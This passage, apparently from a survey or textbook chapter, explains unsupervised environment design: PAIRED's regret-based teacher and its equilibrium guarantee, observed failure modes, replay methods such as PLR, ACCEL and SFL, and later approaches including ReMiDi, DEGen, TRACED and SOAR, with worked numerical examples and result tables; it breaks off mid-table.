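Dennis and colleagues call the general problem unsupervised environment design. A designer supplies an environment with free parameters, and each setting gives one level. In their mazes, the parameters are the positions of the student, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. The teacher is a neural network that places these objects one at a time.

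Their algorithm is called Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. It repeats four steps:

1. The teacher builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The teacher and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three update their policies.

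The estimate uses the antagonist's best attempt because a single success proves that the level is solvable. Suppose both students solve a maze half the time and each makes four attempts. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability $1 - (1/2)^4$, or about 0.94, so the estimated regret averages 0.44. If a perfect student would always solve the maze, the true regret is 0.5, which is close to the estimate. For a coin-flip task, the estimate is also 0.44, but the true regret is zero. The estimate therefore suits mazes, where success depends on the route, but like $p(1-p)$, it would reward a teacher for tasks decided by chance.

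Dennis and colleagues also tried training both students on their ordinary maze scores and rewarding only the teacher with regret. The students learned to solve longer mazes this way, probably because regret is a noisy reward that varies with the other student's luck. The change doesn't alter what either student should do on a given level, because neither can affect the other's score, so each does best by raising its own.

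The maze score includes a bonus for speed. A student that reaches the goal at step $M$, with a limit of $T$ steps, scores

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{M}{T},$$

and a student that never reaches it scores 0. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes. If the antagonist solves one in 10% of the time limit and the other in 60%, the regrets are 0.91 and 0.46. The teacher therefore earns most from the easiest maze that the protagonist can't solve, and has to move on to harder ones as the protagonist learns. Without the bonus, the regret would be 1 in both mazes and the teacher would have no reason to begin with the easier one. "Easiest" here means quickest for the antagonist, which doesn't guarantee that the protagonist will find it easy to learn.

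### The guarantee and its premises

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret, meaning its regret on the level where that is highest, if three conditions hold:

- The three agents are in a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can increase its own reward by changing its policy alone.
- The teacher and the antagonist are jointly playing a best response to the protagonist, so they can't increase the regret even by changing together.
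- The game is zero-sum, so the protagonist loses whatever the teacher and the antagonist gain.

The argument treats the teacher and the antagonist as one player. Let $r(\pi, x)$ be the regret when the protagonist has policy $\pi$ and the other two have the joint strategy $x$, which consists of a level and an antagonist policy. If $\pi^\circ$ and $x^\circ$ are the equilibrium choices, then for any other protagonist policy $\pi$,

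$$\max_x r(\pi^\circ, x) = r(\pi^\circ, x^\circ) \le r(\pi, x^\circ) \le \max_x r(\pi, x).$$

The equality holds because $x^\circ$ is a joint best response. The first inequality holds because the protagonist can't lower its regret by changing only its own policy. The last inequality holds because $x^\circ$ is one of the strategies that the maximum covers. So no policy has a lower worst-case regret than $\pi^\circ$.

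Training may never reach an equilibrium. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the theory doesn't guarantee it will. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) says this is unlikely when both sides are neural networks. It also objects that the original proof uses the minimax theorem, which doesn't hold for such networks.

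The chain of inequalities above doesn't need the minimax theorem, so its conclusion still holds if the agents reach an equilibrium. But gradient training can stop where no small change helps either side. The inequalities then cover only nearby policies, and a very different policy might have much lower regret. Monette and colleagues propose a teacher that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of levels. They prove that this method converges under some technical assumptions, but again only to a policy that small changes can't improve much.

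A weaker result holds if the agents reach an equilibrium but the teacher and the antagonist don't coordinate. In that case, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Regret at equilibrium can't be positive, because the protagonist could copy the antagonist and bring it to zero. Regret can't be positive on any other level either, because the teacher would gain by switching to that level.

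This is little help if the antagonist is a poor student. Suppose both students can solve short mazes but not long ones. The teacher gains nothing by building a long maze, because both students would score 0. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve long mazes, because the teacher never builds any. Neither the teacher nor the antagonist can gain by changing alone, although they could by changing together, so the protagonist may never learn to solve long mazes.

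Dennis and colleagues tested two variants that break this coordination by making the best-performing student the antagonist, one with two students and one with a larger population. In both, the mazes students learned to solve were less complex than with the original method, and the students did worse on unfamiliar mazes, though they still beat students trained with minimax teachers or domain randomization on the hard tests. These results fit the theory, but the same change helped in a later experiment with web pages.

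The game is no longer zero-sum if the teacher's reward includes something besides regret. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for crowded mazes. The teacher then gets 0.8 from a crowded maze with a regret of 0.3, but only 0.7 from an open maze with a regret of 0.7. It can keep building crowded mazes and leave the protagonist's higher regret in open mazes uncorrected, so an equilibrium no longer implies the lowest worst-case regret.

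### When low regret means solving every level

Low worst-case regret is useful mainly because it can imply that the student solves every solvable level. Dennis and colleagues prove this for cases where some policy succeeds on every solvable level and the scores fall into two groups, successes and failures, separated by a gap larger than the spread of scores within either group. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level then has regret smaller than the gap, while one that fails on a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap.

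Other ways of choosing a policy lack this property. Suppose 100 is achievable on every level and a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while another scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. Averaging over random levels favours the second policy, whose mean score is 80 rather than 75, even though it fails on a solvable level. Minimising worst-case regret favours the first, because its worst-case regret is 25 and the second's is 100.

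Minimax training can be too cautious. It prefers a policy that scores 0 on each of two levels to one that scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second, because it maximizes only the lowest score. The first policy's worst-case regret is 100 and the second's is 1, so training that minimizes worst-case regret prefers the second policy.

Researchers still rely on this result. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) presents it as a guarantee that, at equilibrium, the student can solve all solvable levels if the environment's rewards meet the conditions.

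The maze score doesn't appear to meet these conditions. Because of the speed bonus, successes score from 0.1 to nearly 1, while a failure scores 0. Two successes can therefore differ by about 0.9, far more than the 0.1 between the slowest success and a failure. If even the best student needs 80% of the time limit to solve a maze, failing it gives a regret of only 0.28. Taking 50% of the limit in a maze that could be solved in 10% gives a regret of 0.36, so a slow student that solves both mazes can have higher worst-case regret than a fast one that fails the long maze. The speed bonus leads the teacher to start with easy levels, but it also weakens the case that the student will eventually solve the hard ones. The student may still solve them, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

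### Learning before equilibrium

The theorem describes the protagonist's policy at equilibrium, but it doesn't establish how fast the protagonist learns before equilibrium, or whether it learns at all.

Regret can be high even on a level that gives the protagonist nothing to learn from. If the antagonist scores 0.8 on a level and the protagonist always scores 0, the regret is 0.8, higher than the 0.7 for the frontier level in the table. But a protagonist that trains only on its own score can't learn from this level, because none of its attempts scores better than the others. Tzannetos and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing tasks with the measure $p(p^*-p)$, which multiplies the regret by the student's own success rate. It is 0 for the level the protagonist always fails and 0.07 for the frontier level.

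The teacher's reward also falls as the protagonist improves, so a level gives the teacher less reward once the protagonist has learned from it. This usually pushes the teacher to look for new levels, but a level on which the protagonist stays behind the antagonist would keep giving the full reward. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a later car-racing environment, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never caught up, even on simple tracks.

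Recent work with language models has the same theoretical gap. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes training environments as Python programs, and the solver's score with a hint replaces the antagonist's score. *SPADE* proves a similar equilibrium result under idealized assumptions, but acknowledges that it doesn't prove the curriculum is optimal. Sixty percent of the proposer's reward depends on whether the solver succeeds about half the time, rather than on regret.

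### The original experiments

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with an otherwise identical minimax teacher that had no antagonist. They also tested a minimax version with several teachers and students. The students saw only a 5-by-5 patch of the maze at a time, so they had to explore and remember.

In five training runs per method, only PAIRED's teacher kept increasing the length of the shortest route to the goal. Its mazes began with few blocks and short routes and gradually became more complex. PAIRED's protagonists learned to solve mazes with longer routes than students trained by the other methods could. The minimax students did about as well as those trained on random mazes.

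The result depended on how the teacher placed objects. In another design, the teacher decided what to put on each tile of the grid in turn. The longest routes its students solved averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the design that Dennis and colleagues adopted. They suggest that an untrained teacher using the tile-by-tile design mostly produced impossible mazes. Neither student could learn from those, and because both scored 0, regret was also 0 and the teacher had nothing to learn from either. Regret gives a teacher no reason to choose unsolvable levels, but a teacher that never finds a solvable level can't learn from regret to avoid them.

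The researchers then tested the students on new mazes without further training. All the methods did well on simple ones, but the differences were large on two hard mazes that a person had designed:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax teacher | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% solved | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% solved | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five trained students. Trials with the same student aren't independent evidence about the training method. For example, 40% could mean that two students always succeeded and three never did. The ranking is more informative than the exact rates. Jiang and colleagues later surpassed those rates with far less training by replaying high-regret levels from a random generator.

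The second experiment used a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. The free parameters were extra twisting forces that the teacher applied to the robot's joints at each moment. The protagonist and antagonist faced the same forces. After 100 rounds of practice without interference, the researchers raised the teacher's maximum strength from a tenth of the robot's strength to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds.

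At full strength, the minimax teacher drove the student's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. PAIRED's teacher also made hopping harder, but it had to leave the task feasible to earn any reward. In effect, the antagonist's score replaced the hand-set limit on the teacher's strength. When the researchers changed the robot's physical properties, such as its mass, PAIRED's students performed better than the minimax students.

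### A teacher that builds websites

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applied regret to a more complicated kind of environment. The students learned to carry out instructions on websites, such as entering a departure date and a destination in the right boxes of a flight-booking form. The teacher chose how many pages a site had and picked the elements for each page from a set of 40. Of these, 26 were active elements, such as a password box, which added something to the student's instructions. The other 14, such as a banner of product images, were mostly distractions.

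The original PAIRED failed to learn in this environment. Gur and colleagues attribute this partly to the two students having similar scores early in training, which made the regret too small to guide the teacher. They replaced it with a "flexible" regret in which the better student on each site serves as the antagonist:

$$\max(R_A, R_P) - \tfrac{1}{2}(R_A + R_P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|R_A - R_P|,$$

where $R_A$ and $R_P$ are the two students' scores.

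The right-hand side shows that the new reward is also small when the students score alike. It differs from the original mainly in its sign. The original method gave the teacher a negative reward for a site that only the protagonist could use, whereas the new one treats a success by either student as evidence that the site is usable. The drawback is that the absolute value also turns random differences between the students into regret, just as it turns noise into reward in absolute learning progress. If each student has an even chance of scoring 0 or 1 on a task of pure luck, the teacher's reward averages 0.25.

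Gur and colleagues also added a budget term that encourages the teacher to put fewer elements on the page while the better student's score is negative, and more once it becomes positive. They introduced it because both students usually fail on a crowded page with only one useful button, and regret alone then gives the teacher little information about how to make the page easier.

Both changes helped. Students trained with both completed some tasks more than 80% of the time on the easiest versions of the test sites, which they had never seen in training. They did better than students trained on random sites. A fixed schedule of increasing difficulty worked well early on, but its students later got worse because the schedule didn't adjust to their ability.

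Over time, this teacher built sites with fewer pages but more elements on each. At first, about 60% of the elements were active, close to what random choice would give, and the share then rose. Late in training, the teacher began to favour flight-booking fields, such as the departure airport, over simpler ones like a full name.

The budget term can explain part of this pattern, since it directly rewards adding elements when the students succeed. But it depends only on the number of elements added, so it doesn't directly favor active elements over distractions, or airports over names. Regret is a more likely cause of that shift, because active elements give the students more to get wrong, and so more ways for one to outperform the other.

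## How environment designers trained on regret leave the student behind

Dennis and colleagues' teacher built harder mazes as the student improved. In a car-racing game, the same regret reward led a teacher to build easier and easier tracks that the student still couldn't drive.

### A protagonist that never catches up

In the game, the teacher places 12 control points on a grid that define a closed track. The student sees the track from above, gains points for each new stretch of road it covers and loses a little with every time step. Under PAIRED, the protagonist and the antagonist learn with the same algorithm on the same tracks, so at first they differ only by chance.

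Mediratta and colleagues report that early in training, the teacher found tracks that suited the antagonist much better than the protagonist. The protagonist never recovered, and its training scores levelled off below the antagonist's. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became far simpler, and the antagonist kept outperforming the protagonist on them. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive a simple round track.

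The teacher has no incentive to leave such tracks. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.95 on a simple track and the protagonist scores 0.40, while on a complex track they score 0.5 and 0.3. The simple track gives the teacher a reward of 0.55 and the complex one 0.2. The teacher therefore stays with the simple track until the protagonist scores more than 0.75 on it.

Practice would normally close the gap, but the teacher gets the same reward for a gap that will never close as for one that a little practice would close. Mediratta and colleagues think the protagonist was stuck because it explored too little to discover better driving. The teacher could keep the protagonist weak without planning to, just by choosing the largest gap each time.

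The antagonist also lost out, because it stopped getting difficult tracks.

### Narrow designs and three repairs

Mediratta and colleagues found another fault in the maze environment, where the teacher must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward. The teacher's policy often settled on a narrow set of designs, an entropy collapse like the one seen in solvers. The mazes became sparse, and many were empty, so students learned little about getting around walls.

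The researchers tried three repairs:

- An entropy bonus rewards the teacher and both students for keeping their choices varied.
- Imitation trains the protagonist to copy the antagonist, much as Plappert and colleagues trained Bob to copy Alice. It adds a penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_P)$, which is zero when the two students choose every action with the same probabilities. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.
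- Evolutionary search replaces the trained teacher with random edits to stored levels, and uses the regret between the two students to decide which levels to keep.

Imitation addresses the problem in the racing example. If copying raises the protagonist's score on the simple track from 0.40 to 0.90, the teacher's reward there falls from 0.55 to 0.05, and the complex track becomes the better choice.

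The table gives results on unfamiliar test levels: 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, and 12 mazes. The last row shows the strongest existing method in each comparison, either Robust PLR or ACCEL. Both replay stored levels and have no trained teacher.

| Method | Car racing: mean score | Trained on mazes with 25 blocks: tests solved | Trained on mazes with 0 to 60 blocks: tests solved |
|---|---|---|---|
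| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way imitation | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way imitation | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Existing replay method | 531 (Robust PLR) | 64% (Robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus was the most reliable fix. In car racing, it was enough to prevent the breakdown, but the teacher and both students received it, so the result doesn't show whether varied tracks or more exploratory driving was responsible. Adding two-way imitation gave the best scores, and the teacher's tracks developed sharper turns and began to resemble real circuits.

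Imitation was much less reliable in mazes, where the two-way version without a bonus did worse than plain PAIRED. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the students were already about equally good in the sparse mazes, so they had little to learn from each other. The best figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tuned their settings partly on levels used in the final tests.

With evolutionary search, students solved 50% of the test mazes after training on mazes with 0 to 60 blocks. Adding one-way imitation raised this to 79% in a separate set of runs, where ACCEL reached 75%. The researchers didn't try evolutionary search in car racing.

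Like any addition to regret, the entropy bonus means that PAIRED's equilibrium guarantee no longer strictly applies.

### Replaying and editing levels instead of training a teacher

By the time of these repairs, most researchers had turned to methods without a trained teacher. One of these, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), dates from 2021. It sometimes generates random levels, runs the student on them and stores the levels with high scores. Otherwise, it trains the student on stored levels, favouring those with high scores and those it hasn't used for a while.

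Standard PLR also trains the student on the new random levels. Robust PLR uses them only for scoring, so the student trains only on levels the method has selected. ACCEL, from 2022, also mutates stored levels by making small random changes, such as adding or removing walls, and keeps the results that score well. Many small edits can therefore produce a complex level that the random generator would almost never create.

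Neither method has an antagonist. They estimate regret from the student's value function $V$, a network that predicts the student's future return from what it currently observes. One common estimate is positive value loss (PVL):

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\; 0\Big), \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $r_t$ the reward, $T$ the length of the episode and $\gamma$ the discount factor, while $\lambda$ controls how much later surprises count. Each $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the student predicted, and the maximum discards the disappointments. The other estimate, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), uses the best return the student has ever had on the level, $R_{\max}$:

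$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big).$$

Replay avoids the difficulty of training a teacher and takes much less time. In the maze experiments of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, a PAIRED run took 23.5 hours, compared with 6.9 hours for PLR and 5.7 for ACCEL.

These methods give up a teacher that can learn how to build useful levels. PLR finds a useful level only when the random generator produces one. ACCEL edits useful levels it has already found, but the edits are still random. Both work well when useful levels are common, as in small mazes, but large environments where useful levels depend on rare combinations of features are harder. For instance, a random maze can contain a key and a locked door, but the student needs the key only if the door blocks every route to the goal.

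### Regret scores that favour mastered levels

Replay methods also depend on their scores estimating regret well. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested this in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses distance sensors to navigate around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a PLR-trained student always failed to those it always solved. They compared the PVL and MaxMC scores with the student's success rate $p$ and with learnability, $p(1-p)$.

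MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the student had already mastered often ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that an inaccurate value function causes this, since a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't predict its return well.

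This error can favour mastered levels. Suppose a student always scores 0.9 on a level, which is the best possible score, but its value function predicts 0.6 throughout. True regret is zero, but MaxMC is 0.3. Now suppose another level has the same best possible score and the same prediction, but the student always scores 0. True regret is 0.9, but MaxMC is −0.6, because the highest return recorded on that level is 0. PVL has a similar bias because it counts only outcomes that are better than predicted, which are rare for a student that always fails.

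The levels that the methods stored are stronger evidence than the correlations. Rutherford and colleagues averaged these figures over training:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random levels, before selection by $p(1-p)$ | 69% | 0.01 |
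| Selected by $p(1-p)$ | 59% | 0.22 |

An average of 0.01, out of a possible 0.25, with a success rate of 85% means that students almost always solved most of the stored levels and almost never solved most of the rest. By this measure, the levels PLR and ACCEL chose were hardly more useful than random ones. Students also solved the chosen levels more often than the random ones, but the comparison isn't exact because each method trained a different student and some random levels have no solution.

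Rutherford and colleagues propose Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which regularly tests the student on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest $p(1-p)$. Like Foster and colleagues' LILO, SFL selects levels by a fixed rule. The extra testing adds little time in fast simulators, which can run thousands of levels in parallel. A JaxNav run took about 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with standard PLR.

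SFL students did better on their worst levels than students trained with PLR or on random levels in JaxNav, mazes and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with changing rules. Each student's worst levels were chosen from 10,000 random but solvable ones, and the student was then retested on them so that bad luck in the first test wouldn't count against it. In single-robot JaxNav, the average over all levels hardly differed between methods. When several robots had to share a map, SFL beat training on random levels, but the existing replay methods did not.

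Further tests suggested that the regret estimates were the problem. PLR and ACCEL both did better with $p(1-p)$ in place of MaxMC. In single-robot JaxNav, a score of $1-p$ restricted to solvable levels, which is close to true regret, did about as well as SFL. Without that restriction, $1-p$ gave unsolvable levels the highest scores and did poorly, so it would be hard to use where checking solvability is difficult.

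SFL applies only when levels are deterministic and end in success or failure. This excludes tasks decided by chance, where $p(1-p)$ is most misleading. Later work, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), has adopted the measure.

### Regret that training cannot remove

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that a student can stop learning even when the teacher knows the exact regret.

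Their example is a pair of T-shaped mazes. In one the goal is on the left, and in the other it is on the right, but the student can't see which maze it is in. A correct turn scores 1 and a wrong one −1. If the student turns left with probability $q$, its expected score is $2q-1$ in the left-hand maze and $1-2q$ in the right-hand one. The best possible score in either maze is 1, so the regrets are

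$$1-(2q-1) = 2(1-q) \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-2q) = 2q.$$

The larger of the two regrets is smallest when $q$ is one half, where both equal 1. The student can't lower its worst-case regret below 1, so Beukman and colleagues call this regret irreducible.

A coin flip during a level creates no regret, but in the T-mazes the teacher fixes the goal's position in advance. A policy that always turns left scores 1 in the left-hand maze, and regret compares the student with that policy, even though the student can't know when to use it.

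Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where the student scores between 0 and 0.9. Regret there can't exceed 0.9, even if the student always fails, so a teacher that maximises regret chooses the T-mazes every time. The student guesses in them, which keeps its worst-case regret as low as possible. This satisfies PAIRED's guarantee, which covers only the worst case, but the student may never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

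Beukman and colleagues tested Robust PLR with exact regret. When T-mazes were available, the method trained students almost entirely on them, and the students did poorly on ordinary test mazes. In another test, the method could blindfold the student and did so on almost all the training levels, although students still learned to solve many of the test mazes.

The clearest failure was in a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. The correct lever scored 1 and a wrong one −1 when the answer was visible, and 10 and −10 when it was hidden. A student that guesses at random has a regret of about 19.7 on a hidden level, while regret on a visible level can't exceed 2. The regret-based method trained almost entirely on hidden levels, and its students did poorly even when they could see the answer.

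Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, a method that minimises regret in stages. In the maze example, it first trains the student on the T-mazes as usual. It then sets aside those mazes and any levels that look the same to the student, and trains on the remaining levels where regret is highest, while keeping the student's behaviour in the T-mazes fixed. Beukman and colleagues prove that each ideal stage preserves the overall worst-case guarantee and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels.

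With ReMiDi, students did better on ordinary mazes in both maze tests and solved the visible lever levels perfectly. In a test with four simulated walking robots, ReMiDi students scored between 193 and 344, while students trained on regret alone scored between −50 and 126. But ReMiDi requires information about which observations are possible in which levels, and this is often unavailable.

These environments were built to contain a lot of irreducible regret. Beukman and colleagues say such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level. That is probably also why near-exact regret worked in Rutherford and colleagues' robot experiments but failed here.

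### Building the level as the student moves

Newer work has returned to trained teachers, but changes both how they build levels and how they are rewarded. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2025) introduces DEGen, in which the teacher builds a level while the student explores it. The student sees a 5-by-5 area in front of it. Whenever new squares come into view, the teacher fills them with walls, empty floor, the goal, a key or a door, and then the student moves.

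DEGen addresses the difficulty of training a teacher that receives one reward for dozens of choices. The regret estimates are averages over the steps of an episode, so DEGen can reward the teacher for the steps that follow each choice. Squares that the student never sees no longer add noise, and the student's varied movements make the levels more diverse.

The paper also introduces a new regret estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA). If the value function is accurate and the environment deterministic, then at every step the student could have obtained at least the reward collected so far plus the value of its current state. This gives a lower limit on regret:

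$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_t \Big(\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big) - V(s_0).$$

Suppose a student starts a maze with a predicted return of 0.2 and reaches a corridor from which it expects 0.8, but then takes a wrong turn and fails. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.6, because a better policy could reach the same corridor and continue from there. MNA averages such estimates over different stretches of the episode. Unlike PVL, which rewards a level when the student does better than expected, MNA rewards it when the student does worse than its best prospects.

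An overoptimistic value function can still make an impossible level look promising. MNA therefore gives a score of zero to any level the student has never solved. This may also exclude some solvable but very hard levels.

The paper trained students on mazes, on mazes with keys and doors, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. It then tested them on levels designed by people:

| Method | Mazes, 13×13 | Key mazes, 13×13 | Key mazes, 17×17 | Key mazes, 21×21 | Sokoban, 9×9 |
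|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | – | – | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | – | – | 2% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – | – | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | – | – | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% | 49% |

The sizes are those of the training levels. DEGen had a clear advantage only in the largest key mazes, where useful levels are rarest and so hardest to find by random search. It also took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL. In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with the older MaxMC score than with MNA, so MNA isn't always the better estimate.

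The paper also tested a teacher that used MNA but built the whole level in advance. Its students solved 34% of the ordinary mazes and 8% of the key mazes, far fewer than students trained on random levels did. PAIRED's students also did extremely poorly in the key mazes, because of the coordination problem from PAIRED's theory. The antagonist had trained on the same levels as the protagonist and hadn't learned to use keys either, so a maze that required a key gave the teacher little reward.

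Another comparison suggests that a bad estimate can do more harm when a teacher learns to maximise it. When DEGen's teacher trained on PVL or MaxMC, its students did no better than students trained on random levels, and usually worse. In ordinary mazes, PLR and ACCEL still got useful results from MaxMC. Replay can only choose from levels produced by random generation or editing, whereas a trained teacher can learn to build levels that exploit the estimate's errors. But those errors can affect replay too, and PLR with PVL solved only 3% of the key mazes.

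### Predicting or measuring what the student will learn

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACCEL's replay and mutation, so its teacher is also a rule. ACCEL's score, PVL, is a crude estimate of regret and ignores how practice on one level affects others. TRACED addresses both weaknesses.

They argue that part of the student's regret comes from not knowing how the environment works, so to improve the estimate they add a measure of how badly a separate network predicts the student's next observation. They then add "co-learnability", the average fall in estimated regret on the next batch of levels after the student practises a given level. A level gets a higher priority if it is difficult or if practising it seems to help on other levels.

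After 10,000 updates, TRACED students solved 66% of 12 unfamiliar mazes. ACCEL students solved 60% after 20,000 updates, which took 26.6 hours, compared with 13.8 for TRACED. The training mazes' shortest routes and block counts also grew faster under TRACED.

TRACED's prediction term could favour levels with unpredictable observations, the weakness that led Schmidhuber to abandon prediction error as a reward. This problem is unlikely to appear in the maze tests, where movement is deterministic. Co-learnability comes closer to measuring learning, but all the levels in a practice batch share the same credit, so a useless level can get credit for being practised alongside a useful one.

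Li, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*, replace regret altogether, arguing that it is only an upper limit on how much a student could learn from a level. They train a teacher agent and reward it for how much the student's general performance improves after practising on a level. They also encourage levels that give the student varied experiences. They report the best results among methods that train a teacher by reinforcement learning, a comparison that excludes replay methods such as ACCEL.

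A teacher rewarded for its student's progress would gain little from a round track that the student fails to learn, however well another student drives it. It would also gain nothing from T-mazes once further practice on them stopped improving the student. But the teacher gets no reward until the student has trained on a level and taken a test on others.

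## Reward for improvement measured after training

The designer can calculate measured improvement by training a copy of the student on the teacher's tasks, then subtracting the original student's score on the reference tasks from the copy's. The teacher earns nothing for practice that helps only with the practised tasks, although signed learning progress would reward it. But the designer needs reference tasks that represent what the student should learn, and has to train a student to calculate each reward.

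### How SOAR works

Sundaram and colleagues used this reward to help a language model with problems it couldn't learn from directly. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one as the proposer and the other as the solver. The reference tasks are competition mathematics problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts, so training on them alone gives very little signal.

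The researchers split the hard problems into a training half and a test half. This gave 359 and 360 problems from the MATH benchmark, and 714 in each half from HARP, another collection of competition problems. Each round of SOAR then has six steps:

1. The proposer writes 256 questions and an answer to each. Its prompt is the same every time and contains none of the hard problems.
2. SOAR divides the questions into four groups of 64.
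3. It trains four copies of the solver on each group, for ten updates of eight questions each.
4. It tests all 16 copies and the original solver on 64 problems drawn at random from the training half.
5. Each group's reward is the average score of its four copies minus the original solver's score. All 64 questions in the group receive this reward.
6. The proposer's update makes questions from the better-rewarded groups more probable.

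SOAR then discards the copies, and the solver begins the next round with its old parameters. This reset makes rewards comparable, but on its own it would keep the solver from improving. SOAR therefore promotes a copy to be the solver for later rounds when the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01. It picks the group with the highest reward and, from that group's four copies, one with a middling result, which reduces the influence of lucky training runs. The groups that led to promotions also form a small training set of 128 to 256 "promotion questions".

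After a promotion, the same questions bring less reward, because the solver has already learned from them. In one run on HARP, the reward climbed between rounds 18 and 27, dropped after the promotion, and climbed again between rounds 80 and 86. The proposer at first wrote word problems and exercises on basic formulas, and later wrote short, equation-heavy questions in algebra and calculus.

The trained proposer did no better than the original model on the test half of MATH, so it had learned to write useful practice for hard problems it still couldn't solve.

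### Progress on problems the model had always failed

To test the promotion questions, the researchers trained new solvers on them together with the hard training problems. The table gives the share of hard test problems that solvers answered correctly in one attempt, or at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 32 attempts | HARP, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
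| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems only, with four times as many attempts at each | 1.4% | 12.4% | – |
| Hard problems and SOAR's promotion questions | 1.7% | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Hard problems and 128 human-written MATH questions | 2.1% | 21.8% | 11.9% |

The untrained model solves some of these problems at a low rate, even though it failed 128 times in the earlier test. If its true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

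SOAR raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH from 0.5% to 1.7%, which is weaker evidence than Sundaram and colleagues suggest by calling it a fourfold improvement. Direct training with four times as many attempts per problem reached 1.4%, and both this figure and SOAR's 1.7% have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The results with 32 attempts are better evidence, since the promotion questions nearly doubled the share of problems solved and the extra training attempts added much less.

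The promotion questions come only from runs that reached several promotions, which could make SOAR look better than it is. However, solvers trained on 128 new questions from the finished proposers did about as well on MATH, at 19.1%. Solvers trained on human-written questions did slightly better, so SOAR is most useful when no suitable human-written questions are available.

### Comparison with a difficulty reward

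The researchers also trained three proposers on the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero*, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. They trained new solvers on 128 questions from each finished proposer, together with the hard problems. On MATH, these solvers reached 14.1% with 32 attempts, compared with 19.1% for solvers trained with questions from SOAR's proposers. On HARP, the figures were 9.6% and 11.2%.

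The difficulty-trained proposers were also less reliable. One of the three produced questions that led to little or no progress on any benchmark, while the others could be highly effective. Three proposers are too few to estimate reliably how often such failures happen.

The next table compares the questions. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct questions in a set of 128. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the questions were well posed and the answers correct.

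| Source of questions | Vendi score | Well posed | Correct answer | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 34.9 | 54% | 23% | 42% |
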